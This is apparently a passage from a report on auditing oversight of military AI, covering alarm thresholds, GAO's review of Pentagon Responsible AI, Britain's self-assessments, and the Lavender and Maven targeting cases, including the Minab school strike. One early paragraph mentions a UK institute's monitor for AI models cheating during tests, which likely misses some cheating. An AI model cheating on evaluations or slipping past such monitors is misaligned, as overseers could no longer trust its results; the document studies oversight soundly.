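A less sensitive alarm can catch more problems. In this illustration, the river-crossing agent takes 2,000 actions a night, five of which break the rules, and an officer needs ten minutes to investigate each alarm.

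| | Sensitive alarm | Less sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of breaches it flags | 90% | 60% |
| Share of proper actions it flags by mistake | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real alarms a night | 4.5 | 3 |
| False alarms a night | 20 | 2 |
| Time needed to investigate them all | About 4 hours | 50 minutes |
| Breaches found by an officer with one hour | About 1 | 3 |

On the sensitive setting, the officer has time to investigate only six of about 24 alarms and will find roughly one breach. On the less sensitive setting, the officer can investigate all five alarms and find three breaches. The sensitive setting would be better if four hours were available. The right setting therefore depends on how many people are on duty, and one that worked with three officers may fail when two of them are sent elsewhere.

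A monitor tuned to raise fewer alarms will miss some breaches, and the dashboard won't show them. The UK AI Security Institute uses a monitor to detect cheating by AI models during tests. Its Frontier AI Trends Report explains that the institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. The institute still treats the monitor's results as a lower bound, because some cheating may have escaped detection.

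A brigade can make a similar check by having the monitoring cell read a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm. In the example, the less sensitive alarm misses two breaches a night among nearly 2,000 unflagged actions. If the cell reads 100 of these each night, it will find a missed breach about once every ten nights. After a month it will have found perhaps three, which is enough to show that the alarm misses some breaches but too few to estimate precisely how many.

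## Auditing whether a defence ministry follows its own rules

An audit checks whether units across a defence ministry have monitoring cells, keep their logs and give somebody time to read them. Monitoring can find breaches that a unit's alarms miss, but only if all three are in place. The main recent example of such an audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), published on 14 October 2026.

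### The steps of an audit

Auditors start with a list of AI systems, because they can't examine one they don't know about. Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, but they were still collecting information and thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. GAO noted in a review of generative AI that the Department of Defense is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies must submit. An earlier inventory by the department left out classified activities, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An agent that helps choose targets is more likely to be classified than one that books travel, so the list is probably least complete for the systems whose mistakes would do the most harm.

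Next, the auditors pick a sample. Suppose 19 of the 378 uses, or 5%, break a rule. If the auditors pick ten uses at random, they have a 59% chance of missing all 19. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, they would have to examine about 54. A better plan is to examine every system that contributes to strikes and a random sample of the rest.

The auditors then compare practice with a written rule, which is difficult if the rule has no threshold. GAO used its own AI Accountability Framework, which sets out key practices for governance, data, performance and monitoring, to audit a single AI system for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security. OrangeSlices AI's *GAO: AI: Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reports that the department had fully implemented four of 11 practices, partly implemented five and not implemented two.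 The two it had not implemented were documenting where the development data came from and assessing whether the data were reliable, and both are specific enough for an engineer to act on.

Auditors test the evidence by asking for the record that supports each answer. They then report to someone outside the chain of command, who has less reason to hide bad findings, and return later to see what has changed.

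### Who can do the auditing

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal office, such as the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division | Closest to the projects, but relies on colleagues' cooperation | Weak, because the leaders it checks control its staff and budget | Can ask, and can appeal to a superior |
| Inspector general | Wide, including classified programmes, though the defense secretary can block some sensitive audits | Fairly strong, though the president can dismiss the inspector general | Has a legal right to the department's records, but cannot order changes |
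| Legislative auditor, such as GAO | Wide by law, but often harder to use for intelligence work | Strong, because it answers to Congress | Can sue for records, but cannot make the department act on its advice |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the ministry or supplier allows | Free of the chain of command, but may want another invitation | None beyond its contract |

A note in the Department of Defense's *FY2024 Annual Performance Report for the DoD Strategic Management Plan* describes the department's inspector general as an independent and objective unit, but places the office under the secretary's general supervision for most purposes.

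The Responsible AI Division has aims that can conflict. Officials told GAO that its task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". Testing often helps adoption, because soldiers are quicker to adopt a tool that has passed good tests, but the two conflict when the division's staff find a serious fault in an agent that a commander wants urgently.

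GAO has no such conflict, but it is slow. An engineer inside the department could open an agent's log immediately, whereas GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A supplier could replace the model inside an agent several times in those two years. It therefore makes sense for insiders to collect evidence continuously and for outsiders to check samples of it.

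### Ten projects out of 378

In its report on the defence bill for 2025, a Senate committee asked GAO to review how the department was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance. From 12 June to 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. GAO's project summaries reflect information up to March 2026.

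| What GAO asked about | Answers for the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Any step to apply the governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one |
| An oversight body set out in guidance | Nine had one or had begun to set one up |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks of operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
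| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |

Most of the projects had or planned a committee, but fewer had worked out what it would check.

Six teams had found risks in using their systems in operations, which is to be expected because every system that might affect a battle carries some risk. The four teams that had found none may be more worrying, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked.

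Three "don't know" answers about monitoring are less damning than three refusals would be, because a respondent may not have known about a plan that a colleague had written. But monitoring needs logs, staff and money, which are hard to add at the last minute. If the person responsible for a project can't say whether anyone will monitor it, an auditor should ask who has budgeted for monitoring.

Some respondents described obstacles that a committee could not remove alone. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force complained that the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models were opaque. According to NPR, officials also wanted more access to people who understood the guidelines.

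### What ten answers can prove

GAO cautions that ten projects are too few to describe all 378. Even if it had picked them at random, four negative answers in ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%. GAO did not choose the projects at random, so even that wide range does not apply. A random sample of 60 with the same proportion of negative answers would narrow the range to roughly 28% to 53%, enough for Congress to know whether the problem was common.

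The answers are also self-reports. Officials have some reason to make their own projects look good, so they probably left out real problems more often than they reported false ones. Seven officials expected continuous monitoring, but auditors cannot check whether it happens until the system is in use.

GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, and a prototype may reasonably lack requirements that a fielded weapon must have. The tenets also come from a memo, so a project whose requirements omitted them had not necessarily broken a binding rule. The four negative answers are therefore evidence that the tenets were missing from the documents engineers work from, but they don't establish that four systems were unlawful or unsafe.

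The department's officials answered the survey in the summer of 2025, when the council that was supposed to help them was barely functioning, if at all, and before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy changed the meaning of Responsible AI. The survey can't show whether conditions have improved or worsened since then.

### Three staff and a council without a charter

Findings about the offices behind the rules are the firmest, because they rest on staffing figures and the AI office's own account of its failures. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the department's AI guidance, while the services and agencies carry it out. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions in the office's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three of them (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with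 department's ambitions*).

The division has three people for 378 uses of AI, or one for every 126. It doesn't have to inspect every use, since the services are supposed to do that, but after meetings, training and other work, three people could hardly give each use a day a year. Ten people would have about 38 uses each. Officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring.

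The Responsible AI Working Council has been the department's permanent forum for this work since May 2021. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Both were reasonable priorities, but they concerned the same subject as the council, and its members might have helped.

Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 Responsible AI plan, and the Air Force struggled to get examples of good practice from others while building its own governance system. The 2022 plan had expected the officials leading this work to report failure modes as well as successes, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible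 AI'* (2022). If one unit's agent misidentifies a common civilian lorry, other units are much more likely to learn from the error if there is a meeting where the unit can report it.

The council stopped meeting within months of the start of GAO's audit, so the prospect of a critical report was evidently not enough to keep it meeting. It still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warns that it could stop meeting again. A charter can't make people attend, but with a set schedule an outsider could notice the problem after one missed meeting instead of eight months.

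The 2022 plan is also behind schedule. In April 2026 the AI office's records listed 29 of the plan's 64 tasks as unfinished, so 35 (55%) were complete. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's targets of 56% for fiscal 2024, 76% for fiscal 2025 and 84% for fiscal 2026. The department was still one task short of its fiscal 2024 target a year and a half after that year ended.

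Bureaucracy Times also reports that GAO found the office counted completed tasks but had no metrics for Responsible AI itself. One useful metric would be the share of fielded agents whose stop command has passed a test in the past six months.

### The Pentagon agrees

GAO recommended that the AI office issue a charter for the council and address the division's workforce needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. GAO also advised Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. GAO cannot compel the department to act, so it has few other options after years in which the department agreed to recommendations with little result.

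A GAO representative told NPR that the department had made neither change as of 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, so it proves little. The Pentagon did not reply when NPR asked when it would act, and GAO has set no completion date.

The number of people in post next year will be a better test of the Pentagon's agreement than a charter, which an official could draft in an afternoon. Pentagon officials had already told GAO that they did not expect to hire anyone, and the department could "address" its workforce needs by studying them or by moving the work elsewhere.

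### The inspector general's missing rulebook

Before GAO complained about unclear roles, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (November 2024) had found that basic policies were overdue. The deputy secretary had set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a directive setting out the AI office's powers, but it was still a draft two years later. Officials said that the directive needed a great deal of coordination across the department and that the office that publishes policy was short of staff.

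The inspector general had planned to examine how the AI office made policy and how it bought and developed AI. After finding the policies unfinished, the evaluators dropped procurement and development from their review and said only that they would consider examining them later. A ministry that is slow to write its rules can therefore receive less scrutiny of its AI systems, because the auditors spend their time on the unfinished policies.

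The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the two recommendations, but it produced an overdue implementation plan. The DoD Inspector General therefore closed one recommendation and left the other open until the office published the directive and a related instruction. The Inspector General also quotes the office's description of its Responsible AI Toolkit as "a voluntary process". An auditor can't fault a programme for skipping a voluntary toolkit, even if it is the department's best tool for following its own principles.

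### When a recommendation counts as closed

The earlier GAO reviews show how long follow-up can take.

| GAO review | What GAO asked for | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and collaboration, 2022 | Seven changes, including clear roles for everyone working on AI | Six closed; clear roles still open |
| Buying AI, 2023 | Guidance for the whole department, then for the Army, Navy and Air Force | One partly addressed; three open |
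| AI workforce, 2023 | A timeline for fully defining and identifying the workforce | Open; no new information as of September 2025 |
| Responsible AI, 2026 | A council charter and action on staffing | Both open in October 2026 |

The department agreed with all seven of the 2022 recommendations. In response to the recommendation on roles, it expected to publish the AI office's charter by October 2024 and a directive on everyone else's duties after that. The charter came out in November 2024, 29 months after the deputy secretary's original deadline. Nine months later the department moved the office to another part of the Pentagon and ordered a new version of the charter. In August 2026 officials estimated that they would finish the new charter and the directive by April 2027.

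GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows how a delay in the central office spreads to the military departments. The three departments agreed to write guidance on buying AI once the central office had issued its own, so one late document held up four recommendations. In the meantime, some Navy commands began drafting their own policy, which is sensible, though they may have to rewrite it. The workforce review has a more basic problem, because the defence department can hardly judge whether it has enough AI specialists until it has identified them. In a 2024 plan cited by GAO, the department promised to assign job codes to its AI staff by September 2026, but warned that it needed more money to finish the work.

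GAO's "closed" status can cover several outcomes. In 2022, GAO recommended that the department write a roadmap for bringing users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The department wrote one but later dropped the platform. GAO reasonably closed the recommendation because the department had adopted alternatives, but a reader who saw only the word "implemented" might think the department still supports the platform.

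GAO also closed a recommendation on performance indicators for AI because the department had published goals and a process for developing measures. In 2026, GAO found no metrics for Responsible AI. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, which concerned AI activities in general. But the case suggests that auditors should keep such a recommendation open until they have seen the first year's figures, because a process for developing measures may never produce any.

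### Compliance on paper and in practice

An auditor who visits the brigade with the river-crossing agent will probably find well-kept paperwork, which is worth reading but mostly records what people intended to do. For each rule, the auditor also needs evidence that would look different if people had ignored the rule.

| Rule | Evidence on paper | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reviews each report | A roster and a log of approvals | The time each officer spent on a report, and the number of refusals |
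| Staff monitor the agent | A monitoring plan with a named officer | What staff did about 20 alarms that the auditor picks at random |
| The stop command works | A test certificate | A timed stop that the auditor orders during an ordinary shift |
| A board oversees the agent | A charter and a list of members | Minutes of a decision that changed how the brigade used the agent |
| Reviewers know their job | Course certificates | The share of planted errors they catch |

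The number of refusals is an especially useful sign of whether officers are really reviewing the agent's reports. Suppose they approved 600 reports in a month and refused none. If tests had found that 2% of the agent's reports were wrong, and attentive officers would catch half of those, the auditor should expect about six refusals. The chance of seeing none is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Either the agent has become far more accurate than it was in testing or the officers aren't really reviewing. The auditor can find out which by checking a few dozen reports against the original images.

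As with the strike log in the contract clause, auditors should start from the reports that reached the strike planners, not from the approval log, so that they can find any that bypassed the officer.

Short-notice visits help, since a brigade with six weeks' warning can hold an overdue board meeting and write up the minutes before the auditors arrive. Auditors who arrive during an attack can copy the logs that night and leave interviews until the following week, so that they don't take staff away from the checks they came to examine. A missing entry from a busy night isn't automatically misconduct, but if entries go missing whenever the brigade is busy, the rule doesn't work under pressure and the brigade needs more staff or a simpler rule.

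### Britain's self-assessment

The UK Ministry of Defence has a more regular system than the Pentagon, but it relies on organisations to assess themselves. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the body that runs the ministry's oil pipelines, each have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every year, each officer submits a statement on whether their organisation follows the ministry's AI policy, with evidence that an auditor could examine. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from these officers.

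The ministry acknowledges that its work on responsible AI is at a "formative stage", and that it needs more specialists and more structured support for the senior officers. It also concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", but the summary gives readers little evidence to test this strong claim. GAO counted answers, including unflattering ones, while the British summary tends to report what "most", "several" or "a minority" of organisations said. It would be more convincing if it listed how many AI systems each organisation had and how many had passed an assessment.

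The senior officers' job is to make sure that suitable processes exist and that people know where to take a problem. They don't test or certify systems, and they aren't responsible for assuring individual ones. This is sensible, because a senior leader can't inspect every drone, but it means that a statement can describe the processes accurately while a particular agent is misidentifying buses.

An AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which includes academics and critics, gives the ministry outside advice. The panel met ten times between 2021 and October 2025 and has reviewed draft policies and real cases. But advising on a policy is different from auditing whether units follow it.

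The British system nonetheless has an advantage over GAO's survey, because it covers every organisation every year. Parliament's auditors could build on it cheaply by picking three of the 17 statements at random each year, asking for the evidence behind them, and tracing one AI system in each chosen organisation from the statement down to its logs. No senior officer would know in advance which statements would be picked, so all 17 would have a reason to keep their evidence in order.

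### Secrecy, lost staff and reorganisation

Secrecy keeps systems off the list, limits who may examine them and removes findings from the published version of an audit. For example, GAO removed some information from a sensitive report to produce its public 2022 review. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since an enemy could exploit knowing which agents fail in fog. But a ministry can usually publish, without revealing capabilities, how many systems it has, how many the auditors examined, how many failed and how many it has since fixed. Auditors with clearances can give the details to a few members of the legislature in private.

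A supplier's trade secrets can keep information from auditors, just as classification can. If the Air Force's own staff can't see how a model was trained, neither can an auditor who relies on the Air Force's files. The auditor can still test the model's behaviour if given a working copy.

Losing staff harms audits in a different way, because auditors depend on people who remember why they made a decision. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce, without assessing the effects on readiness and workload, according to a GAO review covered in Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. More evidence is needed before blaming these cuts for the gaps in Responsible AI. But the independent test office lost most of its staff in the same year, so auditors now have fewer test results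 to examine and fewer people to explain them, and more officials may truthfully answer "don't know".

Reorganisation can make it unclear who should answer. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center led the department's AI work from 2018 until 2022, when it merged with three other organisations to form the present AI office. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the move could bury its work. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, disagrees. He says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office can now move faster and concentrate on delivering AI, partly because it no longer has to run its own business office.

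Both could be right. The office may well deliver tools faster under an official whose job is technology. But its Responsible AI staff are now separated from the deputy secretary by an extra layer of management, whose managers are responsible for delivering tools quickly. To delay a popular agent, the staff would first have to persuade the people trying to field it.

A ministry can reorganise without losing its audit trail if each open recommendation moves to a named successor on the day of the change and keeps its original deadline. The successor should be able to request more time by giving a reason, which the auditors would publish. The records would then show that GAO made the recommendation on roles in March 2022 and that the department has repeatedly postponed it, rather than just showing a due date of April 2027.

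## How the checks held up in the Gaza and Iran campaigns

In Gaza and Iran, officers had to rely on safeguards while attacking hundreds of targets a day with the help of AI. Auditors usually study safeguards in offices, long before or after such use. People formally approved the attacks in both campaigns, but neither military has published a full account of how they did so. The available evidence consists of a few official statements, fewer named witnesses and a great deal of anonymous testimony.

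### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military used several AI decision-support systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommended buildings to bomb. Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and a system called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked man had gone home.

The main allegations about Lavender come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. His *Lavender* (+972 Magazine and Local Call, April 2024) draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war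 the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour per name, the work would take 18,500 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list had 3,700 mistakes, and a check of the target's sex would catch only the women among them. The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list.

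The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. The two accounts may differ less about the software than they seem to, because a database that scores people could fit either description. The main disagreement is over how long analysts spent reviewing each target. The military could probably settle that by publishing the median review time, without revealing anything about its intelligence sources.

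Some of the allegations have more support than others. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, had said publicly that an AI system produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where analysts used to produce 50 a year. In December 2024 The New York Times reported, from military records and interviews, that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that might endanger up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. The civilian limits are therefore better established than the review times and the error rate, which still rest mainly on the six officers Abraham interviewed.

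The error rate is also easy to count twice. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a study of targeting governance for the think tank cep, Küsters and Conradie (2026) cite law professor Jessica Dorsey's statement that only around 90% of targets were legitimate. This is probably the officers' figure repeated, not a second measurement. They also cite a 2025 Guardian investigation, co-written by Abraham, which found that the military's own data indicated that 83% of those killed were civilians. That figure covers the whole war, including attacks that may not have involved AI, so it can't show what Lavender contributed.

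Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants. Abraham's sources said officers decided what score put someone on the list, and that this threshold kept changing. When the officers defined a militant more broadly, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers.

An error rate measured before officers lower the threshold doesn't apply to the list afterwards. Suppose a list of 20,000 names is 5% wrong, so it has 1,000 mistakes. Officers then lower the threshold and add another 20,000 names, half of them wrong. The list is now 27.5% wrong, but the error rate on file is still 5%, which was correct when it was measured.

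### Maven and the first day in Iran

The US air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to attack a target, and proposed weapons and a line of attack. An officer could then choose by clicking on a screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to need eight or nine systems for this.

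Anthropic's Claude, which became part of Maven in late 2024, could also list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries. After an attack, the combined system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's total. Brian Hudson, citing Reuters, writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all the strikes.

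The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave a similar number for the targets it had hit. The two groups may not be the same, because the United States had kept lists of fixed sites in Iran for years.

Officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike, but Congress could not confirm this. When asked whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have "that kind of fidelity" and was not looking for that much detail, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

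### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes how staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Many children were still there when the missiles hit.

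Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. Airwars, a London research group, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168 in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, including an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian authorities had earlier reported at least 175 deaths, and some American reports put the number at about 180.

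Part of the spread in death tolls may come from confusion over whether 168 is the total or only the number of children. The Associated Press says Iranian state media reported 168 dead in total, while CNN says state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. Airwars' figure is the most useful because the group publishes names and ages that others can check.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the databases. Cohen reported for CNN in July on what commanders knew, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, and Common Dreams summarises an earlier CNN report. Albergotti (2026) describes how staff would normally have checked such a target, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Together, these reports suggest that there were at least six chances to catch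 the error.

| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2016, a fence and a separate entrance divided the school from the base | The target database still listed the building as military | Satellite images, described by Common Dreams |
| In 2019, an analyst noticed the change | The analyst recorded it in a tool that had no link to the target database | Press report summarised by The Decoder; an unnamed official gave Associated Press a similar account |
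| Staff reviewed the building several times | Nobody updated the database | The Decoder |
| Before the strikes, databases warned that the intelligence was badly out of date | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings | Unnamed sources, in Cohen |
| Commanders could order an optional check of the intelligence | It is unclear whether they did | The Decoder |
| Reviewers look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike | They presumably saw nothing wrong | Inference from normal practice by former officials, in Albergotti |

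The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years late, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. An analyst could therefore do the job properly, as the one in 2019 apparently did, without changing the target list.

Old data is only part of the explanation, though. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, but the fence was there by 2016. If both reports are right, the old imagery already showed the change, and the reviewers either missed it or never compared the imagery with earlier pictures. A rule against old imagery would have helped only if a newer picture had prompted someone to re-examine the site.

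The repeated reviews could even have made matters worse. If a database records the date of an entry's last review but not the date of its evidence, each careless review makes the entry look more current.

At least one person, and probably several, approved the target. Central Command maintains the target list and military lawyers examine it, and Albergotti's sources say a site known to be a school would have been removed. But the lawyers, reviewers and commanders all seem to have worked from the same entry. In the earlier calculation of layered checks, a shared fault like this gets past every layer at once.

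Israel was fighting the same war, and its intelligence services could have provided a separate check on this target. But two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed or cross-checked it with the Israeli military. Identifying the school did not require secret intelligence either, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

### Human error and the pace of the campaign

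Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human error. The base was a "deliberate target", which staff select in advance from intelligence and satellite images, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. In their account, analysts missed changes in the imagery, as well as information anybody could have found, and a machine might well have done better.

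The opposing view is that AI has made targeting too fast for people to catch such mistakes. Küsters and Conradie argue that the United States and Israel both give a person formal authority over every target but organise the work in ways that make real control improbable. They cite automation bias, opaque outputs and incentives against slowing down. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

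Both views could be partly right, but Minab fits the second one poorly. The school was a fixed building on a list that staff had compiled over many years, and the missiles hit it on the first morning, before the campaign could have worn anyone out. At 30 minutes per target, 21 reviewers on 12-hour shifts could have checked 1,000 fixed targets in the two days before the war. If Central Command lacked the reviewers or the time, it had planned more strikes for the first day than its staff could check.

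Cohen's sources describe roughly that decision. Databases carried warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, and senior commanders approved the strikes anyway for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. This supports the view that hurry contributed to the mistake. But the hurry came from commanders, who could have left the doubtful sites for the second week, since a naval base was not going to move.

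AI may still have influenced the decision by making it possible to attack 1,000 targets in a day. Maven can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes, and a commander with that capacity will be tempted to look for enough targets to use it. But AI can't explain the whole pace. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening assault as nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq, and that earlier assault was carried out without language models.

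Gaza fits the argument about speed much better. If the officers Abraham cites are right, software produced names faster than anyone could examine them, so reviewers barely examined them. Küsters and Conradie treat the two campaigns as examples of the same failure, but the remedies differ. More time per case would have helped with Lavender's names, but a reviewer with a whole afternoon to study the Minab entry might still have approved it unless they also checked a different source.

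### What is known about AI's role in Minab

No public evidence shows that an AI system put the school on the target list. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, carried by the Oman Observer). Klare calls AI's role unclear, but in summarizing Central Command's preliminary assessment, he also writes that the school was added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision".

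Küsters and Conradie go further, writing that it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school as a target. Their support for this is thin. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing", which suggests that its author doesn't agree with them.

The most important claim came in October. According to Crust News, which cites Bloomberg, the Pentagon's unpublished report attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. The claim is third-hand and comes through a minor outlet, so it should be treated with some caution. If accurate, it outweighs the officials' remarks in March, because the investigators had interviewed the people involved by October.

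It would still not show what the AI did. Maven may have proposed the school. Or staff may have put it on the list themselves and assumed that the software would flag a bad entry, or read a model-written summary instead of opening the images. In the first case, engineers need to fix what the system recommends. In the others, the system may have worked as designed while its users misunderstood what it had checked.

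The legal duty to verify a target applies whether or not AI found it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes from the preliminary findings that the United States violated this duty. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo explains that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The State Department did not consider the mission's report credible.

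Systems like Maven can flag old data and prompt users to obtain newer images. Bo also argues that if staff had used such a system without configuring those functions, that would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions. The choice of settings would then be a legal matter as well as a technical one, and commanders would have good reason to find out who had chosen them.

### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

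In late 2022, at the direction of Congress, the Pentagon created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office heavily after taking charge in 2025. Wes Bryant, who had led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped it from updating no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Bryant's account is the best evidence about staffing because he gave his name and had worked there.

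Bryant also said the list was well known to be out of date while he was still in the job. The analyst's note went unseen in 2019, three years before the office existed. The error therefore predates the cuts, which removed people who might have found it. Nobody can say whether those people would have gotten to one school in Minab within a year. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality, but the public evidence doesn't support a claim that strong.

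The shortage of targeting specialists predates Hegseth's tenure. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Both points seem fair, since a commander who can't hire more specialists within a week can still attack fewer places.

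Human Rights Watch reports that American forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several sources of intelligence, consulting teams that knew the civilian surroundings and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike. Each of these steps requires people, and Maven does not obviously replace them. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that introducing Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate.

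A rise in deaths doesn't prove that Maven caused it, because a force may also have carried out more strikes or fought in more crowded places. But supporters of AI targeting often claim that it protects civilians, and they should be able to produce the figures. Küsters and Conradie make the good point that precision achieves little if the number of targets rises too fast for anyone to catch the wrong ones. If a system halves the error rate but its users attack three times as many targets, mistakes rise by 50%. Palantir has recently put civilian protection at the centre of its message, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), so it has a commercial reason to help measure whether AI targeting does protect civilians.

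### The unpublished inquiry

Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April, which Central Command has held since. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In the latest coverage, from mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest.

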